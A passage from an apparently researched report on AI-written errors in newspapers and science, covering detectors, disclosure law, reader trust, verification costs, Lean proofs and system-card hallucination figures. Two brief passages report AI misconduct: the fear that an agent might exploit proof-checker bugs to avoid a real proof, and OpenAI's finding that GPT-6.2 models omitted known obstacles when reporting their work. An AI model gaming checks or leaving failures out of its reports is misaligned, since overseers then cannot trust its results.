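At the three national newspapers, occasional contributors such as politicians and executives wrote most of the flagged opinion pieces, and regular columnists wrote almost none. As with the reading list, the AI-written text came mainly from people outside the newsroom.

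AI-written text can also reach human-written articles through the people they quote. Russell and colleagues found 1,376 articles with at least one long quotation that Pangram classed as AI-written, and in 973 of them the rest of the article seemed to be human-written. Some of these quotations probably came from statements that press officers drafted with AI, although Pangram is less reliable on short passages.

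#### How far to trust the detector

Pangram divides a text into segments, estimates how likely each is to be AI-written, and combines the results into a label. The company reports that it wrongly flags about one human-written news article in 100,000. Russell and colleagues, some of whom work for Pangram, tested it on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, which were almost certainly written without ChatGPT. It flagged five, or 0.1%. At that rate, fewer than 190 of the 17,059 flagged articles, or about 1%, would be false alarms. A 0.1% error rate would have been far too high for the search for fabricated references, but it matters little here because AI-written articles are common.

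A second detector, GPTZero, agreed with Pangram on 490 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human-written, but on only 392 of 500 that it had labelled AI-generated. GPTZero may have missed many of the other 108, but if it was right about them, more than a fifth of Pangram's "AI-generated" labels would be wrong.

Even an accurate detector can't settle a dispute over a single article. In November 2026, *The New York Times* published an essay by a psychotherapist about families divided by politics. Readers posted Pangram results suggesting that AI had written more than 70% of it. *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the psychotherapist denied using AI, which the newspaper forbids its contributors to do. Pangram also flagged several of his other recent essays. Random errors are unlikely to explain that many flags,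 but something in his style could be triggering false positives. Russell and colleagues dealt with this problem by studying ten reporters who had published before and after ChatGPT's release. Pangram flagged almost none of their earlier work and 40% of their articles from 2025. The same comparison would help here if the psychotherapist has enough older essays to test.

#### AI use is not the same as error

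The 9.1% figure measures how often newspapers publish AI-written text, not how often that text is wrong. A weather report that software writes from good data may contain no errors.

Russell and colleagues manually checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written for errors. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. In one flagged article about a county meeting, most of the quotations did not match the official transcript. In another, a newspaper describing its own history claimed to print five days a week, when it prints two.

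The difference is too large to be chance, but AI may not be the whole cause. AI-written articles are more common at small newspapers, which have fewer editors to catch anyone's mistakes. The reviewers probably also missed many errors in both groups, because they could find only errors they could check against public records. Maier, who asked people with first-hand knowledge of the events, found errors in far more than 5% of newspaper stories.

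Human-written articles may still account for more of the errors overall because they far outnumber AI-generated ones. If both samples were representative, about 4,000 of the AI-generated articles in the study would contain a hallucinated claim, compared with about 8,500 of the human-written ones. The 8,500 figure is very uncertain because it is based on five faulty articles.

Newspapers rarely tell readers when an article was written with AI. Russell and colleagues took one article flagged for AI use from each of 200 newspapers and found that only seven disclosed any. Of the newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it under conditions, and two banned it.

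### The European disclosure rule

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act has required publishers to disclose when text they publish to inform the public was generated or altered with AI. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026), from the Media and Journalism Research Center, explains that the rule does not forbid newsrooms to use AI or require them to label everything they use AI for.

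Under such a rule, a news supplement that went straight from an AI tool to the printer would need a label. An article like *Berlingske*'s, with invented people in it, would probably not need one if an editor had read it, because the exemption requires only that someone review the text, however poorly.

There is a reasonable case for the exemption. If newspapers had to label every article in which AI had corrected the grammar, readers would soon ignore the labels. Editorial responsibility also gives misquoted people someone to complain to, which the EFF did not have. A publisher that wants to avoid labels also has a reason to have someone read the text.

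But publishers also have a reason to call a quick skim a review, since many readers trust an article less when it carries an AI label. Nobody outside the publisher can tell whether an unlabelled article is human work, carefully checked AI text, or AI text that an editor only skimmed. The exemption for reviewed text will be much more useful if regulators ask publishers for evidence of what the reviewer checked. A site that doesn't answer its email is unlikely to obey a law that requires it to label its articles.

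### What newsrooms require and how they correct

The newsrooms in these cases had very different rules and responded to the errors in different ways.

| Publisher | Rule on AI at the time | Response |
|---|---|---|
| *Chicago Sun-Times* | A draft policy, not yet final | Removed the guide from its digital edition, reported further errors in it, and changed its rules for licensed content |
| *The Philadelphia Inquirer* | No AI-produced content | Removed the guide and promised to look at how it vets supplements |
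| *Ars Technica* | AI-generated material only as a labelled demonstration | Retracted the article, reviewed recent work and fired the reporter |
| *Berlingske* | Internal guidelines | Suspended the reporter during an outside review, then corrected small errors in four other articles |
| *Crikey* (Australia) | A strict AI policy | Took down a series of articles by a writer who had used ChatGPT in editing |

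A ban on AI gives little protection by itself. King Features, *The Philadelphia Inquirer* and *Ars Technica* all had strict rules but still published or sold invented material. A ban also applies to harmless and harmful uses alike. *Crikey* removed its articles because the writer had broken the policy, and Tobitt mentions no factual errors in them.

Rules that require a particular check are more promising. The *Sun-Times* now has its standards team and newsroom editors review all licensed content, a check that was missing before. Such content must also state where it comes from and must not look like the newspaper's own work. *Ars Technica*'s note rightly requires quotations to reflect what the source actually said, but it does not ensure that anyone checks them. A newsroom could require reporters to file a recording, transcript or document for each quotation. A simple program could then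 search these for the quoted words and send the editor any quotation it could not find.

*Berlingske* gave the most thorough response to an error. An outside consultant examined everything else the reporter had written since the start of the year and found no more errors of that kind. *Ars Technica* also found no more when it reviewed its own recent work, but it had an obvious interest in that result after a public embarrassment.

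### Why news has no database to check against

Software can check millions of scientific references without understanding them, because indexes such as PubMed and Crossref list most of the works that could be cited. Most statements in a news story have no such record, and no register lists everyone a reporter might quote. The story may be the first published account of the event. If a witness spoke to a reporter by phone, the only evidence of the exact words may be in the reporter's notebook, and if the witness spoke anonymously, the newspaper has promised not to show it to anyone.

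The records that do exist are scattered. An editor would need a library catalogue for the *Sun-Times* books, the EFF's staff list for its experts and a county transcript for the flagged meeting report. A person can find any of these quickly, but a program would first have to identify the type of claim and where to check it.

The lack of a database therefore does not excuse the best-known failures, which somebody could easily have caught, but it matters more for errors that nobody has found. A blogger recognised the invented books, Shambaugh knew what he had said, and the EFF knew its own staff. When an article invents a bystander at a real fire, there is no real person or employer to complain. Maier found that even real sources seldom report errors to the newspaper, so the known cases probably overrepresent errors about well-known authors and organisations that search for their own names.

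## What these errors do to readers' trust

An error changes a reader's trust only if the reader notices it. A reader who does may begin to doubt the AI assistant's correct answers too, while one who doesn't will go on relying on the assistant. Researchers call rejecting correct AI advice under-reliance and accepting incorrect advice over-reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an experiment on whether people reject more correct advice when their trust is low and accept more incorrect advice when it is high. When a user's first decision differed from the AI's, the researchers recorded whether the user switched.

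Surveys can't detect either mistake, because they ask people how much they trust AI without testing whether they trust the right answers. Suppose 80 of an assistant's 100 answers are correct and a reader believes 80 of them. The reader's trust looks well judged, but those 80 could include all 20 wrong answers.

### What people say they trust

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 20% of people trust news from chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. It is a chapter of the yearly *Digital News Report* from the institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. The 2026 survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to Africa Eco News' *Global trust in news falls to lowest level since 2015*. Trust in chatbot news was 44% among chatbot users and 17% among everyone else. These figures are consistent only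 if about one respondent in nine was a "user", so the word probably means people who get news from chatbots, not everyone who has tried ChatGPT.

A second survey found much higher trust. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (October 2026), the polling company YouGov questioned people in nine countries, including Argentina, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that, in this survey, 72% of those who used AI for news trusted the answers, as did 75% of those who used it for factual questions. The countries differ from those in the larger survey, which may explain part of the gap between 44% and 72%. People may also trust the answers they have received more than they trust chatbot news in general.

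British figures differ even more. The *Digital News Report* found that only 6% of people in the UK said they trusted chatbots' answers, according to Press Gazette. But BBC research from October 2025, which the EBU cites in the broadcasters' report, found that just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. "Information" could include a recipe or a work email, and people may be far more careful about news. Quoting only one of these surveys could therefore give a misleading impression of how much the British trust AI.

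The Reuters Institute also found that more people use chatbots for news in markets where people trust them more. Trust might lead people to use chatbots, or people might come to trust them after using them. A single survey cannot separate these explanations.

### What people do

People can use an assistant without thinking it especially reliable. In the nine-country survey, 64% chose faster and easier answers as a main reason for using AI, and only 21% said they got more reliable information from it than elsewhere. Many also come across AI-written answers without looking for them, and 57% had seen or used one in a search engine in the previous week.

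More Americans are getting news from chatbots, even though many users notice errors. In August 2026, 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, according to the Pew Research Center report *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026). Of those who ever get news this way, 57% said they came across inaccurate information at least sometimes.

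Some of the other 43% have probably read errors without noticing. The broadcasters found significant accuracy problems in 20% of answers in 2025. Even if the rate for ordinary questions today were only 5%, someone who had read 50 answers would have a 92% chance of having seen at least one with such a problem. But more than half of the people who get news from chatbots do so only rarely, and may have read far fewer answers.

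Few people click through from chatbots to news stories, partly because few people get news from chatbots. The Reuters Institute found that 4% of people in 27 markets always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news story, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. Only 9% of people in those markets get news from chatbots. If all the frequent clickers are among them, more than two in five chatbot news users say they usually open the source. Chatbot news users were also more likely than users of search or social media to say they clicked to verify the news. However, a third of them ask the chatbot whether a news source is reliable, which exposes them to its errors a second time.

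Another British survey found less clicking on links. The polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 people for AOP, a trade body for online publishers. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one media link in an answer. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI summary above the results, and 37% for Google's AI Mode, which is closer to a chatbot.

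These are all self-reports, and people like to say that they check sources. Web traffic is harder to exaggerate. Reeves reports that visits referred to leading British publishers' sites fell by 7.1% on average in the first half of 2025. According to the EBU, the *Financial Times* has reported that 25–30% fewer readers arrive from search engines. AI may not be the only cause, and readers who don't visit a newspaper's site may still have checked the answer elsewhere.

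### Citations that readers do not open

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on how citations affect trust, with 303 people recruited online. In March 2024, each participant asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and received answers of up to three sentences. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one or five. Each citation was a number in square brackets that showed its web address only when the participant hovered over it. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the software took the addresses at random from other participants' questions, so they had nothing to do with the answer.

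Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers without citations averaged 7.73, and answers with citations scored significantly higher. Five citations did no better than one. The paper's test statistics imply a small gain of about 0.4 points, and the number of citations explains less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

Even that gain is less certain than it looks, because the main test treated about 3,000 ratings as independent when each person had given ten. Some people are more trusting than others, so one person's ratings tend to be similar. If the correlation between them were 0.3, the 3,000 ratings would be equivalent to only about 820 independent ones, and the difference between the groups would narrowly miss statistical significance.

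Ding and colleagues report that citations raised trust even when they were random. Participants rarely looked at the citations, moving the mouse over one in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or just under 10%. Until they did, a random citation looked exactly like a relevant one. The experiment therefore suggests that people trust an answer more because of sources they have not seen. The benefit seems to have disappeared once participants saw that a citation was random, as those answers had an average trust rating of 7.55, not significantly different from answers with no citation.

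The "valid" citations may not have supported the answers either. ChatGPT wrote each answer first, and the software then searched Google for relevant pages to attach to it. Nobody checked whether those pages backed the answer.

Participants who checked citations gave lower ratings, which Ding and colleagues describe as a decrease in trust. But participants chose when to check, and people tend to check what they already doubt. The researchers' own theory predicts this, because it borrows the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. Checking is therefore as much a sign of low trust as a cause of it. To find out whether checking lowers trust, an experiment would have to randomly assign some people to check.

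Ding and colleagues did not record which answers were correct, so the ratings don't show whether participants trusted the right ones. Participants trusted answers to political questions more than other answers. The researchers suspect that people often phrased political questions in ways that matched their own views, so the answers agreed with them.

### After readers notice an error

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) examined written accounts from roughly 200 people. In the study, 49% said their experience of hallucinations had left their trust unchanged, 20% reported a minor drop and 31% a significant loss. Some of the last group had not heard of hallucinations until they saw one in the questionnaire. After seeing it, one wrote, "Every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure."

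People whose trust stayed the same after an error did not necessarily ignore it, since some may never have trusted AI much. Only six participants expressed unrestricted trust. Many adjusted their trust to the stakes. One relied heavily on ChatGPT for everyday questions and shopping decisions, but would never trust it on important questions outside their own knowledge. However, participants described changes in their trust from memory, which is a poor substitute for measuring trust before and after an error.

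In an experiment reported in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), participants dealt with an advisor who either made errors or did not, while an AI assistant intervened proactively, intervened reactively or stayed out. The errors lowered participants' trust in the advisor and their willingness to use the advisor again. How the AI intervened made no significant difference to that loss. The AI was correcting mistakes rather than making them, so the result applies only loosely to hallucinations, but it suggests that an accurate correction may not restore trust in whoever made the mistake.

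Losing some trust after an error can be useful if readers become more careful about the answers most likely to be wrong. But they may not know which answers those are, because people expect errors on hard tasks, but AI systems also fail on tasks people find easy. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) compares errors on hard and easy tasks and describes those on easy tasks as less humanlike. A reader who has just seen an assistant explain a tariff dispute well has no reason to expect a faulty answer to a simple question about the World Cup.

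Warnings about particular weaknesses might help more than a general reminder that AI makes mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews experiments of this kind. Buçinca and colleagues, for example, told some users in which situations an AI tended to fail and measured how many errors they caught. Other researchers have tried disclaimers and highlighting. The review treats scepticism, verification and reliance as separate outcomes, which makes sense because a disclaimer could increase readers' scepticism without leading any of them to open a source.

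General knowledge of AI seems to make a small difference to trust. Respondents in the nine-country report answered true-or-false questions about AI. According to fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), a researcher's notes on the report, people who knew more about AI trusted it slightly less once the analysis allowed for their awareness of AI products. Knowledge of AI's limitations accounted for most of this difference.

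### Who gets the blame

When an assistant misreports a newspaper's story, readers may blame the newspaper. In the BBC's 2025 research, 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. They held both the AI company and the news organisation responsible. Radio France's reviewer had the same worry about the joke that Gemini presented as the broadcaster's reporting.

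The 42% were answering a hypothetical question, and in practice they would first have to notice the error. A reader might do so by opening the original article, and would then also see that the newspaper had got it right. Trust in the newspaper is at greater risk when a reader learns from another source that the answer was wrong and never sees the article. Surveys of what people would do can't measure how often that happens.

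Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences* found a similar attitude to media companies' own use of AI. It surveyed 2,000 UK adults in April and May 2025 and held six online workshops. Although 63% looked to government and independent regulators to govern AI, people still held media brands directly responsible. That is fair when a newspaper prints AI-written text, but less fair when an AI company's product misquotes a newspaper that had no chance to see the answer first.

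A news organisation's reputation can also make an AI answer more believable. In AOP's survey, more than 90% of people who completely trusted the cited source trusted the answer, compared with about 25% of those who neither trusted nor distrusted the source and about 10% of those who completely distrusted it. Reeves (2026) concludes in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* that publishers lend their credibility to AI products.

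This is a correlation from a survey, and publishers have an interest in it because it strengthens their case for payment from AI companies. People who trust the BBC completely may also be more trusting in general. Still, the gap between 90% and 10% is very large, and the name of a source probably makes some difference. If it raises trust, it does so for false answers as well as true ones. Gemini credited broadcasters with statements they had not made, and readers who trusted those broadcasters would have had more reason to believe the statements.

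### News labelled as AI-made

Readers are much less comfortable with AI-written news than with AI answers they have asked for. fg-zettelkasten reports that 12% of respondents in the nine-country survey were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 19% with news made mostly by AI with some human oversight, and 67% with news made by people. Respondents expected AI to make news cheaper to produce but less transparent and less trustworthy.

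Human oversight added just seven points. Publishers might have hoped for more, since an editor's review exempts AI-written text from the European disclosure rule. Perhaps readers doubt that the review would accomplish much. In the Ipsos survey, 43% said they would be more likely to trust the use of AI in news if someone fact-checked the output. "Fact-checked" is a more specific promise than "human oversight", but the two surveys asked different questions, so they can't show which wording earns more trust.

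These answers concern AI-made news in general. Readers may behave differently with an actual article, because its subject, the newspaper's name and the quality of the writing also matter. This is a practical question, since Simon reports that 24% of respondents had seen a label on some content in the previous week.

Russell and colleagues found hallucinated claims much more often in AI-generated newspaper articles than in human-written ones, so some distrust of articles labelled as using AI would be reasonable. But they found none in most of the AI-generated articles, and readers cannot tell from a label which claims are false. If readers trust labelled articles less and believe the rest, a newspaper that hides its use of AI will keep more of their trust than one that admits it.

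### Whether to believe the rest of a paper

A scientist who finds a fabricated reference in a paper has to decide how much of the rest to trust. Proposals for correcting or retracting such papers do not settle this, because they only cover what journals should do.

Reviewers' scores are not much evidence of how these errors affect trust either. Some papers with hallucinated references scored well at ICLR, but the reviewers had probably not noticed that the references were fabricated. A direct test would be to give two groups of reviewers the same manuscript, point out a fabricated reference to only one group, and compare how the two groups score the methods and data.

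Some loss of confidence is justified, because a fabricated reference is evidence about how the author works. Suppose 1,000 authors write one paper each, and 100 of them never check what a chatbot writes for them. If 20% of the papers by these careless authors contain a fabricated reference, compared with 0.5% of those by the 900 careful authors, the careless authors would produce about 20 affected papers and the careful ones between four and five. A reader who finds a fabricated reference should then raise the probability that the author is careless from 10% to about 82%.

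A reader who finds a fabricated reference in a paper has reason to doubt the other parts a chatbot is likely to have written, especially the other references and the summary of earlier research, which the authors may have got in the same way. A table of measurements is less suspect, particularly if the authors have published their data. In a paper about an experiment on mice, a fabricated reference in the introduction is a reason to check the measurements more carefully, but it is poor evidence that the authors invented the data.

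### When checking is worth the time

Readers can't check everything, and it would be a waste of time to try. Checking pays when

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the text contains an error, *L* is the loss if the reader relies on that error, and *c* is the cost of checking. This assumes that the check would find the error. If it would find only half of all errors, the left-hand side is half as large.

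The broadcasters' journalists could spend hours checking one answer. If a thorough check takes two hours and the chance of a significant error is 20%, their figure, then checking is worthwhile only when an error would lose the reader more than ten hours' work, or something of equal value, which rules it out for someone who wants to settle an argument at dinner.

When the stakes are higher, readers can also do the research without AI instead of trusting the answer or checking it. Suppose this takes 90 minutes and leaves about as few errors as a thorough check. The table compares the choices when a check takes two hours and when it takes 20 minutes, as it might if the assistant displays the supporting passage beside each claim. The times leave out the few seconds the assistant needs to answer.

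| Use of the answer | Loss from an error | Expected loss if unchecked | Best choice if a check takes 2 hours | Best choice if a check takes 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling an argument | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | Use it unchecked | Use it unchecked |
| Briefing a colleague | 4 hours | 48 minutes | Use it unchecked | Check it |
| Publishing a news story | 20 hours | 4 hours | Research it without AI | Check it |

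With a two-hour check, using the AI answer takes the journalist 30 minutes longer than the research it was supposed to replace. AI text saves time only if generating, checking and correcting it takes less time than doing the work without it, or if an error would matter so little that nobody needs to check. A newsroom that counts only the minutes saved on the first draft will overestimate the benefit.

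Readers can often save time by checking only the claim that matters. A journalist who needs one figure from a long answer can look it up in five minutes. If the figure has a 20% chance of being wrong, checking it saves time on average whenever the journalist would lose more than 25 minutes to a mistake. The participant who trusted ChatGPT with shopping but not with important questions was roughly following the same rule.

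The rule also explains why reviewers seldom check references and why authors should. In early 2026, the Lancet audit found a fabricated reference in one paper in 277. If looking up 40 references takes 40 minutes, a reviewer who checked every paper would spend about 185 hours for each affected paper found. But if an author takes 40 references from a chatbot, there is a 33% chance that at least one is fabricated, even if only 1% of the chatbot's references are fabricated and errors are independent. Checking is therefore worthwhile if a fabricated reference would harm the author more than losing two hours of work, and a year's ban from arXiv is far worse than that.

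The people who could check published text for errors often don't bear the loss when it is wrong. Suppose an AI-written article has a 20% chance of containing an error that would waste five minutes for each of its 10,000 readers. The expected loss is one minute per reader, so a 20-minute check isn't worthwhile for any one reader. But the expected loss across all readers is about 167 hours, and an editor could prevent most of it with a two-hour check. The editor's newspaper loses much less than the readers do, because few of them will notice the error and fewer will complain.

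An AI company has a similar reason to check too little if readers blame its assistant's errors on the news organisations the assistant cites. Those organisations have the strongest reason to want the answers checked, but they usually can't check them because the assistant writes each answer on request and shows it only to the person who asked.

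## How to measure factual errors across large volumes of text

To decide whether a text is worth checking, a reader needs some idea of how often texts like it are wrong. Nobody can read millions of papers, articles and AI answers, so software has to do much of the checking. How much it can check depends on the kind of text.

| Kind of text | What software can check | What a person still has to judge |
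|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Whether every step follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement means what the paper claims |
| Reference | Whether a database has a matching record | Whether a missing record means an invented work or a gap in the database |
| Claim with a cited source | Whether a passage seems to support the claim, with some mistakes | Whether the claim goes further than the passage |
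| Fact in a news story | Whether other published pages agree | Whether those pages are right, current and independent of one another |

### A proof that nobody had to take on trust

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The check doesn't depend on the reputation of the proof's author, so it works equally well on AI-written proofs.

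On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), the proof came as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for formal proofs, with a four-page note and no paper. At one line a second for eight hours a day, reading it would take about 590 days.

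Lean's users certified the proof as correct the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

1. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem Alpöge's code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
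4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. Rubinstein searched the code for hidden assumptions and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independent checker then accepted all 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems rely on. Rubinstein ran the check with Claude Code, another Anthropic product, but published his scripts so that anyone could repeat it.

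Proof checkers can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says that AI models became very good at finding these bugs in 2026, and that some people feared an AI agent might exploit one to avoid writing a real proof. He has not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. His answer was con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The Lean community used it to check the Riemann proof. No reference checker or fact-checking program has such a guarantee, so researchers have to measure how often those programs are wrong.

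Even when a proof is checked perfectly, people still have to check that the formal statement means what was intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the statement in the code is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The code still compiles because Lean checks only that a statement is well formed until someone tries to prove it.

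In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena counts 290 results with code and finds that in about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code covered its main result, much as a reader might assume that a real reference supports the sentence it follows.

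Lean also doesn't check the prose around a proof. A paper with a correct formal proof could still misdescribe earlier work or cite articles that don't exist. The check doesn't explain the proof, either. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the Riemann proof with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, and its second draft is 265 pages long. The draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions and proves none of them outright. The Lean check establishes that the theorem is true, but mathematicians must read the guide to know whether it describes the proof correctly.

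### From references to news

Whether a reference exists is the next easiest thing to check. Zhao and colleagues call this check unambiguous, but gaps in databases and references that mix real and invented details complicate it in practice. They also argue that science is the best case for catching false information, because it has good indexes, strong citation habits and several layers of review. If so, their figures would understate the problem in other fields. That may well be true of news, but the rate of invented references cannot be converted into a rate of factual errors.

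Checking a claim against its source is difficult because it requires judging whether the source's meaning supports the claim. If a news story has no source that software can open, a program can only look for other pages that agree with the story, and those pages may all have copied the same mistake.

### What question-and-answer tests miss

Most tests of factual accuracy avoid these problems by using short questions with known answers. AA-Omniscience, for instance, measures how well models answer questions without search and how often they guess. Such tests are easy to grade, but a single score may not show how inconsistent a model is.

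*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. But they averaged only 86% when each had to answer all four variants in a group correctly on four tries, which takes 16 correct answers in all.

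The researchers estimated the stricter score from the six tries at each question. If a model got a question right in five tries, the chance that four of the six, picked at random, are all correct is 5/15, or one in three, so a single wrong answer lowers the question's score by two-thirds. The score for a group is the product of the scores for its four questions.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 | Expected if every try were independent |
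|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The last column is the single-try rate raised to the sixteenth power. The models did much better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it got wrong only some of the time. Asking each question only once cannot distinguish these two kinds of error. They need different remedies because asking again may expose an occasional error but not one the model always makes.

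These percentages are a poor measure of how often AI-written science and news is wrong. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a panel had failed it. The models had no web search, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading pictures. Only 12 of the 544 questions test whether a model can tell that something did not happen or does not exist, the skill closest to avoiding hallucination.

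People answered the original question in each group correctly 90.8% of the time, which was below the single-try score of the 12 best models, though no person was asked the same question 16 times. That figure excludes questions that fewer than three out of four people got right, which the researchers had already dropped. On one dropped question, about an event that never happened, three out of four people named a real treaty. A human comparison is useful because readers might otherwise assume that people make no mistakes on easy questions.

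Question-and-answer tests also count errors that authors and editors would remove before publication, so Zhao and colleagues regard the rates of invented references in experiments as an upper limit for published papers. Questions with one right answer cannot test whether a 900-word article omits the most important fact.

### What OpenAI's system cards report

The companies that run AI assistants could measure errors in ordinary use far better than outsiders can, because they have the conversations. But OpenAI's recent system cards concentrate on an unusual subset, the conversations that users flagged. The hallucinations chapter of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a single section, "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users". *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) use the same heading.

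Flagged conversations are useful for finding weaknesses, but they are not a random sample. They contain more errors than ordinary conversations, and only the kinds that users notice. OpenAI also built tests for disallowed content from difficult cases, and it warns that the error rates on those tests do not represent average use.

Relative improvements are just as hard to interpret. FeedBagel's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* repeats OpenAI's figure of 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than an earlier model on high-stakes subjects such as medicine and law. A reduction of that size could mean a fall from 20% of claims to 9.5%, or from 2% to just under 1%. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, the reduction was 37.3%.

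For GPT-5.2, which OpenAI described in a system card in December 2025, the company used prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations. An AI grader with web access checked the answers. The technology site Aigazine gives these results:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

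GPT-5.1 did worse than its predecessor on both measures, so a newer model is not always more accurate. The first row also differs from OpenAI's earlier chart of production traffic, which gave GPT-5 Thinking 4.5% incorrect claims and 4.8% of responses with a major error. The later figure is about a quarter of the earlier one for claims, but about 50% higher for responses. A model with the same name is unlikely to have improved on one measure and worsened on the other, so the difference probably comes from the prompts or the grading. Comparisons among the three models in the table are valid, but comparisons with results from another test are not.

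Claim-level checks can miss misleading omissions. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding, from the newest card, that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. If a model reports that it analysed the survey data but leaves out that half the files would not open, the sentences in its report may all be true.

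### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Grading large volumes of text requires an automated judge, and the judge will make mistakes. Researchers can correct for these if they know the judge's recall (the share of real errors it flags) and its specificity (the share of correct claims it leaves alone). The flags come from two groups of claims:

flagged share = recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

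Solving for prevalence, the true share of claims that are wrong, gives

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 12% of the claims in a set of news articles as false, with a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The estimated true error rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07/0.75, or 9.3%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The table shows how the judge would classify 1,000 claims at true error rates of 9.3% and 1%.

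| Out of 1,000 claims | 9.3% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims that the judge flags | 75 | 8 |
| Correct claims that the judge flags | 45 | 50 |
| All flags | 120 | 58 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 62% | 14% |

If the true error rate is 1%, six out of seven flags are false alarms. An uncorrected count of flags would put the error rate at 5.8%, almost six times the true rate.

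The corrected estimate is only as accurate as the figures for recall and specificity. If the specificity in the first example were 0.93 instead of 0.95, the estimate would be 6.8%, not 9.3%. Measuring specificity on 500 correct claims would leave a margin of error of about two percentage points, which alone could move the estimate by 2.3 points either way. That margin is tolerable when the true error rate is about 9%, but it makes the estimate useless when the rate is 1%.

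Some checkers are too inaccurate for any correction to help. In Badalova and Mayr's test of five reference checkers, HalRef flagged 73% of the faulty references and 75% of the sound ones. The formula divides by recall plus specificity minus 1, which is slightly negative for HalRef. HalluCiteChecker had a recall of 55% and a specificity of 72%, which gives a divisor of about 0.26. An error of one percentage point in the flagged share would become an error of almost four points in the estimate.

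The judge's accuracy can also vary between kinds of text. Suppose 5% of claims are wrong in both English and Hindi articles, but the judge's specificity is 0.95 in English and 0.92 in Hindi. Researchers who used the English figure for both would estimate 5% for English and 8.8% for Hindi, and might conclude that the Hindi articles were less accurate. They need to measure recall and specificity separately for each language and type of text they compare.

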